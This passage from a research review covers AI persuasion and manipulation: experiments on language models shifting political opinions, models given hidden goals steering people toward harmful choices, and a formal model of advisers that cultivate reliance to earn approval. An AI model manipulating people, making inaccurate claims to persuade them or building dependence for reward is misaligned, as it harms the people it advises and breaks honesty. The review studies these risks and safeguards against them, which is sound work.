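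### Persuasion on 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

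People in the average condition moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what various changes added:

| Change | Extra movement in points |
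|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Prompt to provide facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

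The reward model closely resembles a reliance model. Fitted to 56,283 conversations, it predicts how far a person's opinion will move, given the conversation so far and a proposed reply. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion furthest.

With this help, the effect of a small Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9. So the model had about two-thirds of its final effect before anyone used data on what persuades people. The commercial models were more persuasive to begin with, but their average gain was much smaller, and in one of the two experiments there was none. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference. The researchers also had the reward model choose among replies written under the same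 prompt, so a less restricted version might add more.

Later training also matters. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The difference seems to come from OpenAI's *post-training*, the training that follows the initial training on text. The methods OpenAI used are not public.

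Personalization added surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the models people's initial opinions and reasons, training on personal data such as age and party, and using a personalized reward model, but none of these added more than one point. Perhaps a person's messages during the conversation already provide most of the useful information.

The instruction to provide facts and evidence was not specific to any issue, and it was the most effective prompt across issues ranging from housing to national security. It transferred across topics without new fitting, whereas Li and Yin needed a separate network for each of their four tasks. The evidence covers only political issues, British adults and typed conversation. The reward model is weaker evidence of transfer because it was fitted to conversations about the same pool of issues.

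### Persuasion and false claims

The models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim on average. But the changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. Overall, an automated check rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to provide facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. Using the reward model with open models reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

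Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. In those conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones.

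### AI against professional persuaders

These experiments left unclear whether models are persuasive by human standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people who tried to change strangers' opinions on ten British policy questions. The models were told to provide information but had no special training in persuasion.

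| Human persuaders | Movement they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

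The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. AI led on all ten questions, and no individual did better than the average AI.

In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

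The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with how much they thought the other side had made things up (0.05).

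Much of this competence therefore seems to be knowledge of subjects such as tax and immigration, which a model can deliver faster than a person can type. That complicates the second step of the critics' argument, which treats information about the task and information about people as separate. It also means that the kind of AI Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, one without a model of people, might still be persuasive. But the experiment can't rule out that knowledge of people mattered. A model still has to choose which facts to mention, and making more claims may work because it gives the model more chances to find an argument that suits the listener. Even at human speed, a model with no persuasion training matched some of the best debaters in the world.

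Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to take part, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

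In these experiments, the models' prompts named a persuasion strategy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much such guidance adds to a model's influence when the goal is harmful. They asked 233 people to imagine either shopping decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

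One version of GPT-4o was instructed to help. A second had a hidden goal, with 100 points offered in its prompt for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychology literature.

| Version of GPT-4o | Shifts to a harmful option, shopping | Shifts to a harmful option, emotional problems |
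|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The summary by Sabour and colleagues gives slightly different shopping figures for the first two versions, 35.8% and 62.3%.)

The list of tactics did not significantly change these rates, and it may have made the model less subtle. On the shopping problems, 29% of people who talked with the version that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those given the version that had only the goal.

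The conclusion that a hidden goal is sufficient goes too far, though, because both manipulative versions also received the person's personality test scores and instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the tactics, and the tactics seemed to produce larger changes in people's ratings on the shopping problems.

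Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison with far more people and a less elaborate prompt. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In another, they told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when told not to deceive, but the effects on people did not differ significantly. In finance, the instructions to manipulate helped on only one of four measures.

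On health, however, the version with only a goal was less effective than information cards at strengthening opinions people already held, and the version told to manipulate was better at reversing opinions. Results also differed between India and the other two countries. A model's persuasiveness on one subject or in one country therefore doesn't reliably predict its persuasiveness in others, even if some of it carries over.

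The two experiments suggest that these models could already steer people before the researchers gave them a goal. Li and Yin had to record hundreds of people's decisions and fit a network before they could pursue a harmful target, whereas Sabour and colleagues only had to write a prompt. The third step of the critics' argument, that the same competence serves any target decision, is therefore easier to satisfy with a language model than with a small reliance model.

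### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the framework's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the corresponding danger level as exploratory. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments are part of this programme, and the manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro are based on their method. Testing with people is slow, but it measures actual changes in belief and behaviour.

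Anthropic used simulation to test whether AI agents based on Mythos 5.1, no longer its newest model, could run an influence campaign on their own. A version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautions that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

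Other tests measure whether models agree to persuade people rather than how well they do it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* follows up a 2025 test in which many leading models readily tried to talk people into crimes, and finds that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini models had become worse. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding scored six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings and concluded that manipulation varies with the task. A model that manipulates in one setting but not another might be equally capable of manipulation in both.

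None of these results shows where the ability came from. Developers test a model after training, when the effects of the initial training text, post-training and any reward based on people's reactions are already mixed. A saturated test wouldn't help separate them, because a model that scored near the maximum before a round of training has little room to improve.

### What training for team accuracy might add

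The argument that reliance models stay narrow and tied to one task depends on the system learning about people only by advising them, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' networks do. But a language model that has only advised doctors about lung scans can also argue about rent control or ask for a donation, so narrow training offers weak protection.

The same evidence weakens the critics' case at least as much. If language models could already persuade people before team-accuracy training, then the training didn't create that ability, and banning the training wouldn't remove it. A hospital that trained its language model only to read scans correctly would still have a model that is good at persuading people.

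An experiment could measure how much the training adds by comparing the same model's influence on unrelated topics before and after. Researchers would keep the original model and train two copies on the same lung scans. One copy would be rewarded when the doctor's final diagnosis was right, and the other when its own answer was right. New participants would then each talk with one of the three versions about subjects such as rent control or a savings plan, without being told which one.

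Suppose the original model moves people by 10 points and both copies move them by 11. The extra point then comes from something the two kinds of training share, such as clearer writing, not from the reward for team accuracy. If the copy trained for team accuracy moves people by 14 points while the other still moves them by 11, that reward has added 3 points of influence that carry over to unrelated topics, and the critics would have a strong case.

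The comparison would need some care:

- All versions should write replies of similar length, since a model that had merely learned to write more would probably make more claims and persuade better.
- Researchers should look for the best prompt for each version. Otherwise, an ability that was present all along but hard to bring out could look new.
- The versions should argue for wrong answers as well as right ones, because an adviser that had only become better at explaining the truth would not support the critics' argument.
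- The experiment would have to be large. When Hackenburg and colleagues detected a gain of 0.8 points from their reward model, the experiment had 19,812 participants.

Their comparison of models with and without the reward model is the nearest existing evidence, but it differs from this experiment in important ways. The reward model selected replies for persuasion, whether or not people ended up with correct beliefs. It chose among a model's replies without changing the model, and the test topics were much the same as those in the fitting data.

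Training for team accuracy might also add information that a test on unrelated topics would miss. Text from the internet wouldn't show that one doctor at this hospital gives in to a second objection, or that another ignores anything marked below 90%. To measure this, researchers could have the original model and the trained copy argue to the same doctors for wrong diagnoses on old scans with known answers. If the copy misled these doctors more often than the original did but was no better at persuading strangers about rent control, the training would have added information about these doctors to a general ability to persuade that the model already had.

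## Confining the reliance model to the interface

When developers optimize an AI adviser for team accuracy, some part of the system will learn how people respond to advice, but developers may be able to choose which part. This proposal splits the adviser into two components. The answer component produces a recommendation and a calibrated probability that it is right. The interface layer decides how to present them, and developers train only this layer on people's reactions.

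In the lung-scan software, developers would train the answer component on scans and confirmed diagnoses. That component might output "clot, 70%", and the interface layer might then show the doctor "85%".

### What crosses the boundary

In the strictest version, the answer component passes only the recommendation and the probability to the interface layer. With two possible answers and a whole-number percentage from 50% to 100%, it can send only about a hundred different messages, or less than seven bits per scan. This restriction would help even if the answer component were a language model already good at persuasion, because a recommendation and a number leave little room for persuasion.

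Some displays require more information to be passed to the interface. Li and Yin's reliance models also took in the details of the case, including the sex or race on which two of their harmful targets depended. An interface layer that received only "high income, 70%" could not have treated men and women differently when they had the same prediction.

In the other direction, the answer component should receive the truth about past cases and nothing about how people reacted. It should therefore not receive doctors' signed reports, which the display may have influenced. Later scans are still an incomplete record. If a doctor stops suspecting a clot because of the display, the patient may never get a second scan, and then the answer component never receives the correction.

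The proposal also rules out some of the methods described earlier, because they build facts about people into the part that works out the advice. Bansal and colleagues trained the adviser itself to suit a person with a given accuracy, and one of Amin and colleagues' two advisers imitates people's judgments, including mistaken ones. Noti and Chen's design is much closer to the proposal because it keeps the risk algorithm separate from the policy for showing its estimates.

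The display function of Vodrahalli and colleagues needs only the adviser's output, not access to its inner workings. They point out that the output has to be calibrated, because otherwise there is no way to tell which adjustment would help. A developer with an uncalibrated adviser would have to correct its probabilities first and then adjust them for people. Under the proposal, the correction belongs in the answer component and the adjustment in the interface layer.

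### What the product contains

A product based on Vodrahalli and colleagues' display function would need only *α* and *β*, and the developer could keep the networks and the 7,871 responses used to train them. The product would not need the user's age, sex or education, which is why the researchers felt free to use such details in the fitting.

Someone who wanted to mislead people could do little with these two numbers, because the display function can't change the recommendation or make a weaker recommendation look more confident than a stronger one. Setting both numbers to zero would make all advice look like a coin toss, and a very large *β* would make all of it look certain. Either setting could do harm, but it couldn't steer people towards a chosen answer in a particular case.

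A learned policy that picks a display case by case gives the interface layer more power. The policy of Buçinca and colleagues is a list of 64 types of situation with the best of four kinds of help for each. The list is tiny, but to find out which situation applies, the product has to ask each user four personality questions, test them on three problems without help, and keep a running record of how often they are right on each kind of question. The product therefore contains a profile of every user, even if the estimates behind the list stay with the developer. It can also hide the recommendation altogether.

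Altered explanations use the reliance model the most. For every new case, Li and Yin's method runs five searches and averages the results, and each search checks up to 100 small adjustments against the reliance model. A product that explained new cases this way would have to include the reliance model or connect to a server that runs it.

| Design | In the product | Kept by the developer | What the interface layer can change |
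|---|---|---|---|
| Display function | 2 numbers | Two networks and 7,871 responses | How confident the adviser looks |
| Policy that picks the kind of help | 64 choices and a profile of each user | 256 estimates and the records of 142 people | Whether the recommendation and explanation appear |
| Altered explanations | The reliance model and a search procedure | The records of 272 people | How much each feature seems to count |

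### What confinement achieves

Li and Yin made people's decisions less fair without any access to the AI that gave the advice. An interface layer can therefore hold all of the ability that worries the critics, and that ability can be misused even if the answer component is honest. Confinement puts what the system has learned about people in a known place, where the developer or an auditor can act on it, but doesn't reduce how much the system has learned.

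Confining the reliance model to the interface lets people inspect its adjustments. The software can record the honest probability next to the displayed one, and an auditor can look for patterns in the difference. If the display added 5 points for most doctors but 20 for those at the end of a long shift, someone would have to explain why. A single network trained directly on doctors' decisions might not contain an honest probability to compare with.

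The hospital could also forbid the interface layer to move the confidence by more than 10 points, or to show two doctors different figures for the same scan. Such limits are easy to state for a number but much harder to state for an explanation. Li and Yin, for example, penalized explanations that contradicted the recommendation, but this did not prevent the harm.

Finally, the developer can delete the reliance model once the display is ready. Deleting Vodrahalli and colleagues' model would achieve little, because they published the data and anyone could fit the networks again. Deletion also makes the product harder to maintain. Li and Steyvers found that people change how they read an AI's confidence with experience, so the two numbers may need updating. The developer would then have to collect new responses and fit a new reliance model.

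Developers have another reason to keep monitoring how people respond. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for choosing which information to disclose and found that the policy helped more when people followed the advice. If users stopped following such a policy's advice after launch, a developer who had stopped collecting data might not find out.

All of this assumes that the answer component doesn't rebuild a model of people from other data, which a general-purpose AI might do and a narrow scan reader probably would not.

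### Securing the records and checking the policy

Li and Yin recommend teaching people how to interpret AI explanations before they use them, and ask developers to secure the records of how people interact with AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues made their records public, and there is a good case for both choices. Open data lets other researchers check the results, and volunteers who guess the age of paintings have little to lose. A hospital's records of which radiologists defer to a confident alert are far more sensitive.

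Secure records don't prevent misuse by the company that owns them, so somebody also has to check what the interface layer does. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, researchers have hardly begun to work on this. Of the 50 works they reviewed, nine used learned policies, six used rules or thresholds, and the rest used a single fixed intervention. Rules are easy to inspect but cope badly with change. Learned policies can adapt to individuals, but someone must decide what a policy may do, to whom, and how certain it must be before it acts. These are questions that "almost no reviewed work addresses head-on", Moghaddam and Alipour write. Established methods for managing AI systems after launch cover updates to models but not to interventions.

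They propose that developers give every intervention policy a version number, an audit trail, explicit limits on its authority and a way to withdraw it. Their example is a factory floor that workers share with delivery robots. A fixed rule that an auditor can read keeps the robots at a safe distance, while a learned policy decides when a robot should explain its next move or ask a question. A new policy first runs in the background alongside the current one and must pass a test before replacing it.

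In a hospital, the limits might allow a policy to adjust the confidence shown to radiologists but never to hide an alert. If a doctor missed a clot, the version number would show which policy was running that day. These measures would not establish whether a policy was good, but they would let the hospital identify which policy caused the harm and remove it.

### Advice over many rounds

Only 11 of the 50 works observed people for more than one episode. This is a serious gap, because an interface layer could pass every check on a single recommendation and still, over months, change how people rely on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses this possibility mathematically for an AI that can only give advice.

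In the model, reliance *ε* is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round, it changes to

*ε*′ = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades, and *η* is how strongly the latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high *η*. Suppose reliance is 0.20, *η* is 0.10 and *δ* is 0.05. Fading reduces reliance to 0.19, and the message adds 0.08, a tenth of the gap between 0.20 and 1, so the new value is 0.27. If every message has the same effect, reliance reaches about 0.57 after ten rounds and approaches a limit of *η*/(*η* + *δ*), or 0.67, where each message adds as much reliance as fades.

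Oberman's adviser is rewarded for approval in every round. It can either give the most helpful answer or send a *cultivating* message, which is slightly less helpful but builds reliance. Cultivating loses some approval in the current round but raises it in every later round, under the model's assumption that people who rely on the adviser more also rate its answers more highly.

A cultivating message raises total approval only if enough rounds follow it. In Oberman's example, reliance does not fade within a session, and each round counts 95% as much as the one before. A cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 in the round it is sent and, if reliance starts at zero, raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round has 14 rounds after it, and the weighted gains from those rounds total 0.097, just less than the 0.1 lost. In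 a session of 16 rounds, the gains total 0.102, so the best policy starts to cultivate.

The threshold depends heavily on these numbers. If a cultivating message built reliance ten times as fast, it would be worthwhile in sessions as short as three rounds. With the original numbers and no end to the relationship, the best policy would be to cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%, and then give plain answers. If each round counted 99% as much as the one before, instead of 95%, the best policy would be to continue cultivating until reliance reached about 90%.

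### Caps and resets

Oberman shows that a hospital would get only a weak guarantee by certifying at launch that no single message can change doctors' behaviour by more than a small amount. A message can directly affect only the share of behaviour that follows the advice, so its effect cannot exceed the current level of reliance. Every message therefore passes the check automatically while reliance keeps rising, and the launch figure alone does not limit the eventual loss.

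A *cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. This limits how much worse people can do for themselves from now on than they could without the adviser. But if each round counts 90% as much as the one before, even a 5% cap lets a person lose up to half of everything they could have gained. The adviser also still has an incentive to cultivate reliance if there is room below the cap. Oberman treats the cap as given and doesn't explain how anyone would enforce it, which would be difficult because reliance is something people do.

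A *reset* ends the relationship after a set number of rounds and returns reliance to its starting level. If sessions are short enough, as the 15-round sessions were, cultivating reliance is never worthwhile. But a reset doesn't limit how much reliance can change within a session. Messages that each closed a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance could raise it from zero to 77% by the last of 15 rounds.

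I am also wary of assuming that a reset works on people. After a company erases the software's record of a doctor, the doctor still remembers using the software. If some reliance carried over to the next session, cultivating it could be beneficial there.

Neither safeguard reverses actions someone has already taken on an adviser's recommendation. For example, ending the session does not undo the sale of a house.

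### What the model leaves out

Oberman's model is not supported by data from people, and it greatly simplifies how they behave. It treats reliance as a single number, although people may trust the same system about directions but not about medicine. In the model, reliance also fades at the same rate whether the advice turns out right or wrong, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants learned from the AI's mistakes.

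Oberman names three other omissions:

- People may lose skills that they no longer practise, which neither a cap nor a reset would prevent.
- Advice may change what people want, as well as how they try to get it.
- People may use advice without following it. A driver who is told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

The adviser is rewarded for approval, not team accuracy, so the results don't apply directly to the systems the critics have in mind. But something similar could happen with team accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, a person alone is right 70% of the time, and reliance replaces some of the person's answers with the adviser's. Each extra percentage point of reliance then adds 0.1 points of accuracy. If a cultivating message lowered accuracy by one point now and built reliance as slowly as in Oberman's example, it would again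 produce a net gain in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. If the person were more accurate than the adviser, cultivating reliance would only lower team accuracy.

An interface layer needs some record of the past to time its messages in this way. Vodrahalli and colleagues' display function keeps no such record and shows the same figure in the first round as in the hundredth. Buçinca and colleagues' policy keeps a record of each user. Keeping such histories out of the interface layer would make long-term cultivation harder, but it would also make the help less personal.

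### Removing the incentive to work through beliefs

Developers could also change what the adviser gets credit for. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes between removing an incentive to influence people, for example by heavily penalizing influence, and hiding that incentive. Developers hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state, such as mood or beliefs.

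Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt develop a version of this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. A *path-specific objective* removes the path from the system's actions through the delicate part to its reward. It scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

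In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing, and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

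The same method would remove the incentive in Oberman's model. If developers scored every message as if reliance had developed as it would under plain answers, a cultivating message would still lose 0.1 and would never recover any of it, however long the session lasted.

Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate. The preferences still drifted, but less than with ordinary training, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, an adviser might build reliance by being convenient, even if it has no incentive to.

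A more basic difficulty is that a path-specific objective can leave nothing to optimize when the adviser's task is to change reliance. Suppose the software's internal estimate is a 70% chance of a clot. Doctors who see "70%" answer "clot" 60% of the time, and doctors who see "85%" answer "clot" 80% of the time. By the formula from the first section, team accuracy is 54% with the honest display and 62% with the exaggerated one. A path-specific objective that treated the doctor's belief about the scan as delicate would score both displays at 54%, as if the doctor had seen "70%" each time, because the display affects the diagnosis only by changing that belief.

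Developers could compromise by letting the display change the doctor's belief about the current scan while treating general trust in the software as delicate. They would then have to work out how that trust would have developed under the default display. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate this, which for an adviser would require a model of how people come to trust software. That model would have to be more detailed than the one needed for the display function, which the safeguard was meant to restrain.

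A simpler option is to assume that trust stays at its starting level. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that this is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and many of the changes are good for them. A doctor who gradually learns where the software goes wrong will make better decisions, but an objective that held trust fixed would not reward the adviser for helping the doctor learn this.

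Developers would also have to decide which beliefs to treat as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this "a complicated ethical decision". Doctors' confidence in their own judgment seems an obvious candidate, but Takayanagi and colleagues propose to raise team accuracy by changing that confidence.
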